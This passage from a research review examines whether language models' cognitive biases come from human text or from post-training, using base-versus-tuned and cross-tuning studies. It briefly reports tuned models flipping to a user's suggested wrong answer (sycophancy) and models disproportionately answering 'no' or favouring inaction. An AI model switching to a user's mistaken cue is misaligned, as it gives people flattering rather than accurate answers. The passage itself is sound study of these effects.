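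Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and gave each one to four open models in 16 versions that differed only in labels, order, punctuation and similar details. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest, gave the same answer to all 16 versions for 12.6% of scenarios, and the other three did so for at most 1.3%. This is a harsh standard, because even if each of the 15 changes independently altered only 10% of answers, only about 21% of scenarios (0.9^15) would get the same answer every time. Some answers probably also changed by chance, because Oh and Demberg sampled them at a temperature of 0.6.

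The more detailed results suggest that some preferences are real. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer in an average of 16% of comparisons when two outcomes differed only in whether humans or pets would survive, and in 70% when they differed only in gender. A researcher could reasonably ask why this model favours humans over pets, but there is no stable gender preference to explain.

The labels were a problem because the models tended to choose one of them whatever it stood for. Hasan and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions about words such as "probably" and "might", where many models tended to give the same answer, yes or no, regardless of the logic. They scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one for questions where yes was right and one for questions where no was right. A model that always answers yes gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores zero. Only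 9 of 29 models scored above chance. The same pattern could look like belief bias in a test where most of the believable conclusions are invalid, because a model that always answers yes would accept all of them.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond differently when a small change of wording alters the meaning. They took 30 descriptions of behaviour from earlier studies and changed a few words in each. For instance, "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". They asked 374 people and four models to rate how ethical each action was, from −4 to +4. The people's average rating for cutting off the beard rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly moved, from −3.90 to −3.82.

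The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original descriptions, which seems like strong evidence of human-likeness. The correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the altered descriptions. The changes moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42 and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. They moved the ratings of Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments, by 1.25 points, so this extra training made little difference here.

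The result is clearer for the two OpenAI models than for Llama and Centaur. Schröder and colleagues also compared how strongly each model's original ratings predicted its new ones. Llama and Centaur did not differ significantly from people on this measure, although a second analysis did find a difference. None of the four models is a reasoning model, so newer systems may well respond to a changed word where these did not.

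Models can also make mistakes unrelated to the bias being tested. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models problems from the psychology literature and found that their wrong answers were often not the ones people give. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, note that these errors included faulty arithmetic and sound reasoning followed by the wrong answer. Counting every wrong answer as a bias would therefore exaggerate how human-like the models were. Studies need to record which wrong answer a model gives, and preferably the reasoning behind it.

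### Memorised test items

A model that recognises a famous problem may repeat either the usual mistake or the published correction, so it can look more biased or less biased than it is.

A riddle about a surgeon illustrates the second possibility. A boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. Many people fail to consider that the surgeon is his mother because they imagine a man. In July 2025, Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, described a study in which researchers changed the riddle to say that the boy's father was the surgeon. Some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. On the original riddle, this answer would have made them look free of a common human bias, but the altered version shows that a model can give it without working out who the surgeon is.

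Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made the same kind of change to 30 other riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 people in the study answered 50.5% of the original riddles correctly and 80.5% of the altered ones.

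To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words in each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to answer the original correctly and the altered version wrongly. General difficulty with riddles would not produce this pattern, since it should lower accuracy on both versions.

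Models that have memorised a riddle do not always give the memorised answer when the riddle is altered. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Claude's accuracy fell from 99% on the originals to 30% on the altered versions, but Gemini's fell only from 98% to 91%. Fascendini and colleagues tested all nine models without extended reasoning, so the errors may be less common when models reason first.

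Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models fail to check whether a question's content calls for a trick, even if it is reasonable to expect a trick because nearly every question that looks like a riddle has one. Most people answered the altered riddles correctly, so the models aren't copying a human tendency. Their errors look more like incomplete learning, as GPT-4's cipher errors did.

**Three ways to test for memory**

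Researchers can write new items with the same structure as the old ones. Avena and colleagues did this with several classic probability puzzles, and accuracy dropped by over 20% on average. They also found that recent models no longer make the usual mistakes on the classic versions, so those versions can't show whether the underlying weakness has gone. However, some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle despite the disguise. A new version may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory, so people should attempt it too.

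Changing the numbers in a problem can separate several explanations for a model's answer, because each explanation predicts a different answer. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.50 together and the bat costs $1.20 more than the ball. The correct price of the ball is $0.15. Someone making the usual human mistake would subtract $1.20 from $1.50 and say $0.30. A model repeating a memorised solution to the original problem would say $0.05, and one repeating the famous mistake would say $0.10.

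Changing the names and professions in a problem does not change its logic, so it should not affect a model that is reasoning about the problem. Hasan and colleagues describe a study by Jiang and colleagues (2024) in which such changes did shift models' performance on problems like the Linda problem. If a model makes the mistake less often when Linda has a different name and job, its original result was partly due to recognising the problem. If it makes the mistake just as often, it has probably learned something more general, which could still be either a human habit or a faulty rule of its own.

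Researchers can also keep the familiar story but change its structure so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, as in the riddles. Avena and colleagues did this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a losing prize, and the contestant has a better chance of winning by switching to the remaining door. In their version, the prizes are a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep. The host can't tell the sheep apart and opens another door with a sheep behind it, which turns out to be the ordinary one.

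Each of the three prizes is initially equally likely to be behind the contestant's door. If the wanted sheep is there, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If the car is there, the host had a 1/2 chance of doing so. If the ordinary sheep is there, the host could not have revealed it. The probability that the contestant already has the wanted sheep is therefore 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, so the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching, which is the answer to the classic problem.

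### When "human-like" is evidence of imitation

Researchers often call a bias human-like because it goes in the same direction as people's, which on its own is weak evidence of imitation. A convincing case needs the model to match people in four respects:

- Direction: the same change moves the model's answers the same way as people's, including on new items.
- Size: it moves them about as far, when researchers sample the model's answers and compare the raw differences as well as the standardised ones.
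- Boundary conditions: the effect grows, shrinks or disappears under the same conditions as in people. For example, people's estimates move further from an anchor when errors are costly.
- Non-effects: changes that people ignore, such as new option labels, leave the model's answers alone too.

The last two are especially useful for ruling out other explanations. A model that has learned that nearby numbers tend to be similar may show anchoring in the same direction as humans, and perhaps of the same size. But that rule gives no reason to expect less anchoring when errors have worse consequences.

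Hoq and Weninger (2026) show in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* that whether a finding replicates can depend on whether one compares the direction of an effect or its size. In their experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, and some of them saw a label giving an AI system's assessment of each headline. Three models then answered in the role of each participant. The labels had a statistically significant effect on people and on all three models, but they accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 17% in those of Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model.

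People also rated headlines that favoured their own political side about 0.50 points higher than headlines that favoured the other side. GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap of 0.43 points in the same direction, but Llama showed none. The experiment did not include changes that people are known to ignore, so it did not test whether such changes would also leave the models' ratings unaffected.

A model's match with human responses also doesn't show imitation when those responses are sensible. Trusting a headline less after seeing it labelled inaccurate may be good judgement, and a model with good judgement would do the same without imitating anyone.

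A mismatch with human results does not rule out imitation, since the model may have copied people other than those tested, or post-training may have altered what it copied. But human-likeness cannot then be used as evidence of imitation.

Lin proposes that the evidence required should depend on the strength of the claim. To say that a model shows anchoring, researchers need scores that are stable across equivalent prompts and a design that rules out other causes. To say that it simulates human anchoring, they also need to reproduce human results and show that the match persists when the format and task change. Lin's strongest claim is that a model helps to explain how people think, which requires evidence about the model's internal processes. A claim that a model imitates a human bias is about where the bias came from, so it needs evidence about training as well as behaviour.

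### The case for simulation despite these failures

Many researchers who use models to simulate participants accept most of these criticisms. Cui and colleagues recommend using models to supplement human studies, for pilot testing and for checking hypotheses quickly. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that simulation can complement human participants but can't replace them. Even Schröder and colleagues, who advise against using models as participants, think they may be useful for brainstorming, pilot testing and refining materials.

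A simulation can be useful for prediction even if it works nothing like the human mind. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that effect sizes in models correlated with those in people at about 0.85 in one large collection of experiments and 0.5 in another. It also describes work in which simulations of particular people matched their responses in a set of economic experiments 88% as well as those people matched their own responses when they repeated the experiments. Predictions this good could help a researcher decide which of several wordings to try first.

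This defence is strongest when models are used to predict the direction of an effect. It is weaker when they are used to decide whether an experiment is worth running, because they can show effects in up to 83% of the cases where people showed none, so researchers will rarely learn from them that an idea won't work.

Successfully simulating human participants is also only limited evidence that a model imitates human biases. It shows that the model has learned a good deal about how people behave, which is necessary for copying their biases. But a model playing a participant is supposed to predict that person's mistakes, and it may not make them when someone asks for its own advice.

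## Comparing base models with their tuned versions

Researchers can investigate when in training a bias arose by giving the same questions to a base model and its post-trained version. If only the post-trained version shows the bias, post-training seems to be responsible. Replications, which compare a model with people, can't show when the bias arose.

A bias score is already a difference between two conditions, so this comparison takes a difference of differences. If T and C are the shares of answers that fit the bias in the treatment and the control, the change is

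s_tuned − s_base = (T_tuned − C_tuned) − (T_base − C_base)

The controls are needed because post-training changes many answers for reasons unrelated to the bias. If a tuned model picks the cheaper product more often, T and C rise together and the score stays the same.

A rise in the score after tuning could still reflect either imitation or an optimisation failure, depending on whether it came from the example responses or the reward. The base model may also have had the bias already but not shown it, because it did not treat the text as a question to answer. Tuning would then have exposed the bias without creating it, and this possibility is the hardest to exclude.

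### Decoys, sure gains and believable conclusions

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested base models and their tuned versions for the decoy effect, the certainty effect and belief bias. They compared DaVinci (a version of GPT-3) with DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003, T5 (11 billion parameters) with Flan-T5, and Mistral 7B with Mistral-Instruct. They filled templates with different prices, prizes and objects to produce about 7,800 questions, and varied the order of the options.

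In the decoy questions, a model chose between a cheaper product and a better, more expensive one. An added decoy favoured one of them, called the target. There are two decoy scores, one for when the target was the expensive product and one for when it was the cheap one. Belief bias also has two scores, one for valid arguments and one for invalid arguments. As before, a positive score means a bias in the same direction as people's.

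| Model | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheap target | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid | Belief bias, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (base) | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
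| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The pattern is clearest for belief bias. Every base model scored within 0.05 of zero, and every tuned model scored at least 0.19. The certainty effect also rose in all three families, but the rise from T5 to Flan-T5 was not statistically significant. DaVinci-003 chose the option with the lower expected payoff 67 percentage points more often when that option's payoff was certain.

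DaVinci's and Flan-T5's decoy scores have little to do with the human decoy effect. DaVinci's scores are negative because it picked the last option almost every time, whatever the products were. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive of two products in nearly 100% of the control questions, so adding a decoy could hardly raise that share. When the decoy cost even more, Flan-T5 sometimes chose the decoy, and its score fell to −0.18.

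Since the developers of Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct used only instruction tuning, Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning is enough to bring out these biases. They also attribute the increase from DaVinci-002 to DaVinci-003 to RLHF. This is less certain, because OpenAI has not published how it trained the two models, and they may differ in other ways. Later post-training did not increase every bias. In their tests with one example in the prompt, GPT-4 scored lower than DaVinci-003 on the certainty effect (0.20 against 0.43) but higher on the decoy effect with an expensive target (0.38 against 0.00).

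The belief-bias scores also depend on how well a model can do the task. They measure how much more often a model judges an argument correctly when the believability of its conclusion points to the right answer than when the argument is about invented things such as "zint" and "thade". A model that guesses is right equally often in both cases, so it scores zero. A model must understand that the question is about validity before a belief can mislead or help it. Among the GPT-3 models, bias scores rose with accuracy on the logic, so part of the increase may be a side effect of understanding the question. But higher accuracy doesn't always bring more bias. GPT-4 was more accurate than all of these models and less biased on belief than DaVinci-003.

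### Inaction and the answer "no"

Post-trained models also show a bias that people largely lack. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with 285 people from a representative US sample. The questions covered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 situations that set self-interest against the good of a group.

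People tend to prefer harm caused by doing nothing to harm caused by their own action, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly. In the group situations, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

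The second bias is a tendency to answer "no" however the question is phrased. A model might say "no" when someone asks whether to leave an important call to help a roommate, and "no" again when they ask whether to stay on the call. Cheung and colleagues tested this on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. People's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two phrasings, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

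Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chatbot version showed both biases strongly and the pretrained version showed neither. The third version, Centaur, had further training after pretraining, on millions of responses from psychology experiments, and also showed neither bias. Since further training does not always produce these biases, something specific to chatbot tuning probably does.

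Maier, one of the three researchers, told Dolan that aligning the model for chatbot use had caused the biases. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one family of models. Chatbot tuning also usually combines instruction tuning with preference training, and the comparison can't show which one caused the biases.

The base model did not show omission bias, so the tuned Llama probably did not copy it from pretraining text. The tendency to say "no" is even less likely to be copied from ordinary human judgement, because people barely show it.

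**What "no" means**

A yes-or-no answer combines a verdict, a word and a position on the page, and tuning could affect any of them. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these in ten recent models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Half the questions printed "yes" first and half printed "no" first. Let d₁ be the pull toward "yes" when "yes" comes first, and d₂ the pull toward "yes" when "no" comes first. Then

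effect of the word = (d₁ + d₂)/2

effect of position = (d₁ − d₂)/2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a d₁ of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1, where negative values mean rejecting what the question proposes. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and the order of the answers for −0.21. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model showed hardly any preference for rejecting. GPT-5.6-Luna, by contrast, had almost no preference for either word, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42.

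The wording of answer options also matters outside moral questions. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), replacing neutral A and B labels with "yes" and "no" in English questions raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The biased chatbot version of Llama may therefore have learned to favour inaction and, separately, the word "no". The preference for "no" would be a fault in how it answers, with no moral content.

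### Predicting what people did

Bias scores measure one effect at a time, while *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares how well base and post-trained models predict people's behaviour across hundreds of experiments. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from 208,021 participants, with nearly 26 million responses. Each transcript includes the instructions, what the participant saw on each trial, and what they answered. The model processes the transcript from the beginning and assigns a probability to each response.

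Binz and colleagues scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the −log p penalty from pretraining, applied only to the people's responses. A lower value means the model is more human-like. For each experiment, they divided the difference between the base and post-trained models' penalties by the spread of the penalties to get an effect size d. Base models were more human-like on average, with a d of 0.11 against instruction-tuned models and 0.14 against reasoning models. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but they appeared in almost every direct comparison in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families.

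The gap for instruction-tuned models grew across generations of Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so some of the widening may come from gains that were lost in post-training, rather than from tuned models becoming less human-like than their predecessors.

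Post-training might make a model look less human-like simply by making its answers more deterministic. Suppose 70% of people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average log loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms, while a model that gives it 95% has a loss of 0.93. The second model looks less human-like, even though A is the most likely answer for both. Binz and colleagues therefore also counted how often each model's most likely answer matched the person's choice. If post-training had only sharpened the probabilities, this accuracy would have stayed the same. It fell, so sharper probabilities can't be the whole explanation.

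The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models may capture the heuristics and biases in human reasoning, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. They did not measure individual biases, so this remains a conjecture. It also seems to contradict the studies above, in which the base models had few biases and the tuned models had more.

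### Why a model can become more biased and less human-like

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two measures differ. Suppose people choose between two gambles, and the treatment replaces one of them with a sure gain. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | People | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the option when it is a sure gain | 60% | 50% | 95% |
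| Chooses the option when it is a gamble | 40% | 50% | 15% |
| Bias score | +0.20 | 0 | +0.80 |
| Average penalty when predicting people | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1.04 |

The tuned model greatly exaggerates the human bias, so it predicts people badly. The base model has no bias and still predicts them almost as well as possible, since 0.67 is the lowest penalty any model could achieve here. A post-trained model can therefore have a higher bias score and a worse Psych-201 result, and both measurements can be correct. The Psych-201 result is also weak evidence that base models have human biases, because a model can do well on that measure by being suitably unsure.

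Which version predicts people better also depends on the task. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The tuned models did better on games that people play only once, by a ratio of 4.1 to 1, and on choices between lotteries, by 2.2 to 1. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, but lost this advantage as the players built up a shared history.

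Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that post-training moves a model's predictions toward what people ought to do. This makes the predictions more accurate where people roughly follow the norm and less accurate where they bluff, retaliate or return favours. In the one-shot games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The correlation between the equilibrium and people's choices was 0.62.

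The lottery result is more ambiguous as evidence of bias. Tuned models may predict lottery choices better because they calculate expected payoffs more accurately, or because they share people's attraction to sure gains, as the scores from Itzhak and colleagues suggest. An overall correlation with human choices can't distinguish these explanations, but matched pairs of lotteries that differ only in certainty could.

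This result also seems to disagree with Psych-201, where post-training made predictions worse in every domain, including risky choice. Different measures may again explain the disagreement. Shapira and colleagues used the correlation between a model's probabilities and people's choices, which hardly penalises overconfidence. If a model assigns 95% to every option that 60% of people choose and 5% to every option that 40% choose, its probabilities correlate perfectly with the choice rates but incur a high log-likelihood penalty.

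### Anchoring before and after tuning

Unlike the biases above, anchoring clearly appears in base models. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested base models, instruction-tuned models, and distilled models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. All came from the Llama and Qwen families and had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The test had 50 questions with numerical answers, such as Mahatma Gandhi's age when he died. The anchored versions began with an irrelevant sentence, for example "The slot machine stopped on 79."

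Owusu and Feldman did not let the models write answers. They read off the probability of each of nine fixed options and measured how much probability moved when they added the anchor:

distance = ½ Σ |P(option with anchor) − P(option without anchor)|

A distance of 0.2 means that a fifth of the probability has moved from some options to others. The researchers defined a model's certainty on a question as the probability of its top option when no anchor was given.

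More certain models moved a shorter distance, by about 0.04 for each standard deviation of certainty. Once Owusu and Feldman took certainty into account, accuracy made no detectable difference (p = 0.48), so a model that was confidently wrong about Gandhi's age was about as hard to move as one that was confidently right.

People also anchor more when they are less confident, so this could count as a boundary condition that models share with humans. But some of the link between confidence and anchoring follows from how models compute probabilities. Suppose an anchor multiplies the odds of one answer by e, about 2.72. If the model gave that answer a probability of 50%, it rises to 73%, a move of 23 points. If the model was 95% certain of another answer, the anchored answer rises from 5% to only 12.5%. The more certain model looks more resistant even though the anchor is equally strong in both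 cases. Any system that computes probabilities this way would show the same relationship, so it is weak evidence of imitation.

Post-training seemed to strengthen the link between certainty and resistance. Across both families, certainty barely predicted resistance in the base models, with a slope of −0.012 that was not statistically significant. The slope was steeper by 0.072 in the instruction-tuned models and by 0.054 in the distilled ones. Separate results for Llama and Qwen weaken this conclusion. In Llama, the slope was −0.055 for the base model and −0.053 for the instruction-tuned one, so tuning made almost no difference. In Qwen, it went from −0.023 to −0.084. Owusu and Feldman point out that the two base models may express confidence on different scales, which would make the relationship look weaker when their data are combined. Tuning may mostly have aligned the scales.

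The direction of the shifts is more informative about where anchoring comes from. In the base models, at least 92% of shifts were toward the anchor. In the instruction-tuned models, 78 to 86% were toward the anchor when it was high, but only 50 to 64% when it was low, which is not much better than chance. Instruction tuning therefore did not create anchoring in these models, and it made their responses to low anchors less consistent in direction.

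The anchoring in the base models could still come from incomplete learning rather than imitation. In the Gandhi question, both anchors, 64 and 79, were among the nine options. A general tendency to repeat a number that has just appeared would produce the same shifts, even without any influence from people's anchored estimates.

### What else differs between the two versions

Ideally, the two models in a comparison would differ only in post-training, and the researchers would test them in the same way. In practice this is difficult. A base model may answer a question with more questions, so Itzhak and colleagues didn't let their base models write freely. They compared the probabilities of the possible answers, corrected for how likely each answer was in general:

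score of an answer = P(answer given the question)/P(answer given only "Answer:")

Itzhak and colleagues scored the tuned models by reading the models' written answers. In a small test, scoring the tuned models with the corrected method used for the base models gave similar results, so the difference in scoring probably doesn't explain the large gaps. The researchers still list it as a limitation.

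Prompt format can favour either version. Tuned models are trained with a chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turn from the assistant's, and base models generally aren't. Shapira and colleagues tested both versions with and without the template. In the multi-round games, the base models won by 5.0 to 1 with plain text and by 5.3 to 1 with the chat template. Binz and colleagues used no template for their main results because the tuned models predicted people better without one. Format therefore can't explain why tuned models are less human-like in these studies. Nobody has run an equally thorough check on the bias scores from *Instructed to Bias*.

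**Base models that do not follow the task**

Itzhak and colleagues' own follow-up gives the strongest reason to doubt those scores. They put a few unrelated choices in the prompt, such as one between a white and a black shirt, to show the models what kind of answer to give. The Mistral base model's score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct scored without examples. None of the examples involved gambles, so they probably didn't teach the model to choose sure gains. It may already have had the bias and shown it only once the task was clear.

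The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, so this can't be the general explanation. Mistral-Instruct's certainty score also rose with examples, which suggests that the examples did more than clarify the format. But for this bias in this model, we can no longer be confident that tuning created it.

The same problem affects a much larger comparison in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They gave base and tuned models from five families the same multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the suggested answer with it. The Llama 3.1 8B base model flipped 11 times and the tuned version about 5,950 times. In three other families, the base model flipped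 1.2% to 3.9% as often as the tuned one.

Such large gaps are good evidence that tuning matters, but the counts overstate its effect if the base models did worse on the questions without cues. A model that gets the original question wrong can't flip from right to wrong, however suggestible it is. The share of correct answers that flipped would be a fairer measure than the number of flips.

**Top answers and small shifts**

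Sharper probabilities are less of a problem for the bias scores than for the log-likelihood, because Itzhak and colleagues recorded only each model's top answer, which sharpening does not change. However, using only top answers can hide a bias that the base model already has. Suppose a base model gives the sure option a probability of 45%, against 30% when the same option is a gamble. The other option is on top both times, so the score is zero. If tuning adds ten points to both figures, they become 55% and 40%. The top answer now differs between the two cases, and the score on this question is +1. The researchers would report that tuning had created a bias, although the underlying shift is 15 points both before and after tuning. Reading the probabilities of both versions, as Owusu and Feldman did, avoids this error.

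**Base models that have already learned from tuned ones**

The order was reversed in the fifth family that Gupta and colleagues tested. The Qwen2.5 7B base model flipped about 5,580 times and its tuned version about 3,680 times. A possible reason is that Qwen's developers had used earlier tuned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

If tuned models wrote some of this base model's pretraining data, the base model does not reflect human text alone. A bias that post-training gave to one generation of models could enter the pretraining data of the next, and would then look as if it had come from people. By the definitions used so far, it would count as imitation in the later model, though of text that another model wrote. Comparisons with such a base model would underestimate the effect of post-training. Older base models, trained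 before developers used tuned models to write pretraining data, are safer for studying where a bias came from, though they are weaker.

**Unreleased base models**

Developers do not release base versions of the strongest commercial models, so Itzhak and colleagues could use GPT-4 only as a point of reference. Of the four models in the first study by Cheung and colleagues, only Llama had a base version they could test. Huang's measurements of ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show that biases in yes-or-no answers persist, but not which stage of training produced them. The choice is narrowing even among open models, since the latest generations of Qwen have no base versions in the larger sizes. The model that predicted people best in Psych-201 was an older one, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model.

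Comparing a base model with its tuned version can only show that something in post-training changed the score. Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct have different base models and were tuned on different instruction datasets, so the difference between their biases could come from either. Cross-tuning, which tunes each base model on each dataset, can separate the two.

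## Swapping training data, random seeds and training stages

Finished models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them seldom shows which difference matters. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models which of two objects was more similar to a third. Instruction-tuned models matched people's judgements better than the others did. Instruction tuning may be the cause, but tuned and untuned models can also differ in age, size and training text. Statistical adjustment only helps with differences that developers have disclosed.

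Changing one training ingredient gives stronger evidence. If researchers tune two copies of the same base model in the same way but with different example responses, any difference in bias beyond chance must come from those responses. This method is expensive, and the result strictly applies only to the ingredients they tried.

### Cross-tuning two base models

Itzhak and colleagues took this approach in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two base models with public training data, because instruction tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. Tuning on Flan, a collection of language tasks, raised T5's belief-bias score for valid arguments to +0.50, while tuning on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, lowered OLMo's from +0.04 to −0.32. The certainty effect also ended up positive in T5 and negative in OLMo (−0.13).

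In Itzhak and colleagues' causal diagram, bias can come from pretraining, the instruction data or randomness in training. The diagram also separates latent bias, a tendency that a model acquires in pretraining and may not yet show in its answers, from observed bias, which is what a test measures. The Mistral base model's preference for sure gains, which appeared only once unrelated examples had made the task clear, may have been a latent bias. In the diagram, randomness affects only the observed bias. Itzhak and colleagues did not test this assumption, and they had no measure of latent bias apart from the test scores.

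They tuned each base model on each dataset, using three random seeds for each of the four combinations, and tested the resulting twelve models for 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. If biases come from the instruction data, the models tuned on Flan should have similar biases whatever their base, whereas if biases come from pretraining, the similarity should be among the models built on T5, regardless of tuning data.

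Itzhak and colleagues took two shortcuts to reduce the computing resources needed for training. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of numbers that modify their effect. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2. They checked that the shortcuts did little harm using MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, where their models improved on the base model by at least 85% as much as the developers' own tuned versions had.

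### How much the seed matters

A random seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the weights that LoRA trains. Both are arbitrary, so differences in scores between seeds show how much the scores depend on chance. MMLU scores hardly changed between seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.01.

Some bias scores changed a great deal with the random seed. OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. T5 tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and +0.67 for favouring members of one's own group. Researchers who trained only one model could have reported a strong bias, no bias or a reversed bias.

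Averaging over seeds reduces this noise. The averages correlated with the scores of the developers' original tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the original bias patterns largely survived. But these correlations mean the averages account for only 24% and 35% of the variation in the original scores. For about a third of the biases, the average and the original score differed by more than the researchers' threshold for noise. For example, OLMo's average score for the endowment effect (overvaluing something because one owns it) was −0.55, but the original model's was −0.01. Chance could explain part of the disagreement, because the original models had only one seed each, and the two shortcuts could explain the rest.

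### Sorting the models by their biases

A model's 32 scores can be treated as a point in a space with 32 dimensions, where models with similar biases lie close together. Itzhak and colleagues sorted the models by base and then by dataset, and measured how well each sorting matched the distances. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For a single model it is

(b − a)/max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to models in the same group and b is the average distance to models in the other group. The average over all models is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for groups that mean nothing. They repeated the analysis with a separate score for each scenario, which gave 6,000 numbers per model.

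| Sorted by | Silhouette, 32 bias scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The base model matters more than the dataset in both columns. A clustering program given no information about how the models were made also grouped them by base model, with two exceptions.

Itzhak and colleagues also tested six models that other groups had made by tuning Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations. The silhouette was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by dataset. Those groups had adjusted all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole reason that models with the same base resemble each other. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so the division by base model would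 score highest by chance one time in ten.

### Whether the biases come from pretraining

Itzhak and colleagues write on the project's web page that pretraining "overwhelmingly determines" a model's pattern of biases. The silhouette scores don't support such strong wording. By a common rule of thumb, a silhouette below 0.25 indicates little or no grouping, although noise in many dimensions can lower the score even when the groups are real. The distances between models are easier to interpret. On the 32 bias scores, models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, and models with the same dataset were about 4% closer to each other than to the rest. The dataset's effect was also statistically significant in the scenario-level analysis.

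The averages over seeds show that individual biases behave differently. Information bias is the tendency to seek information that cannot affect a decision.

| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
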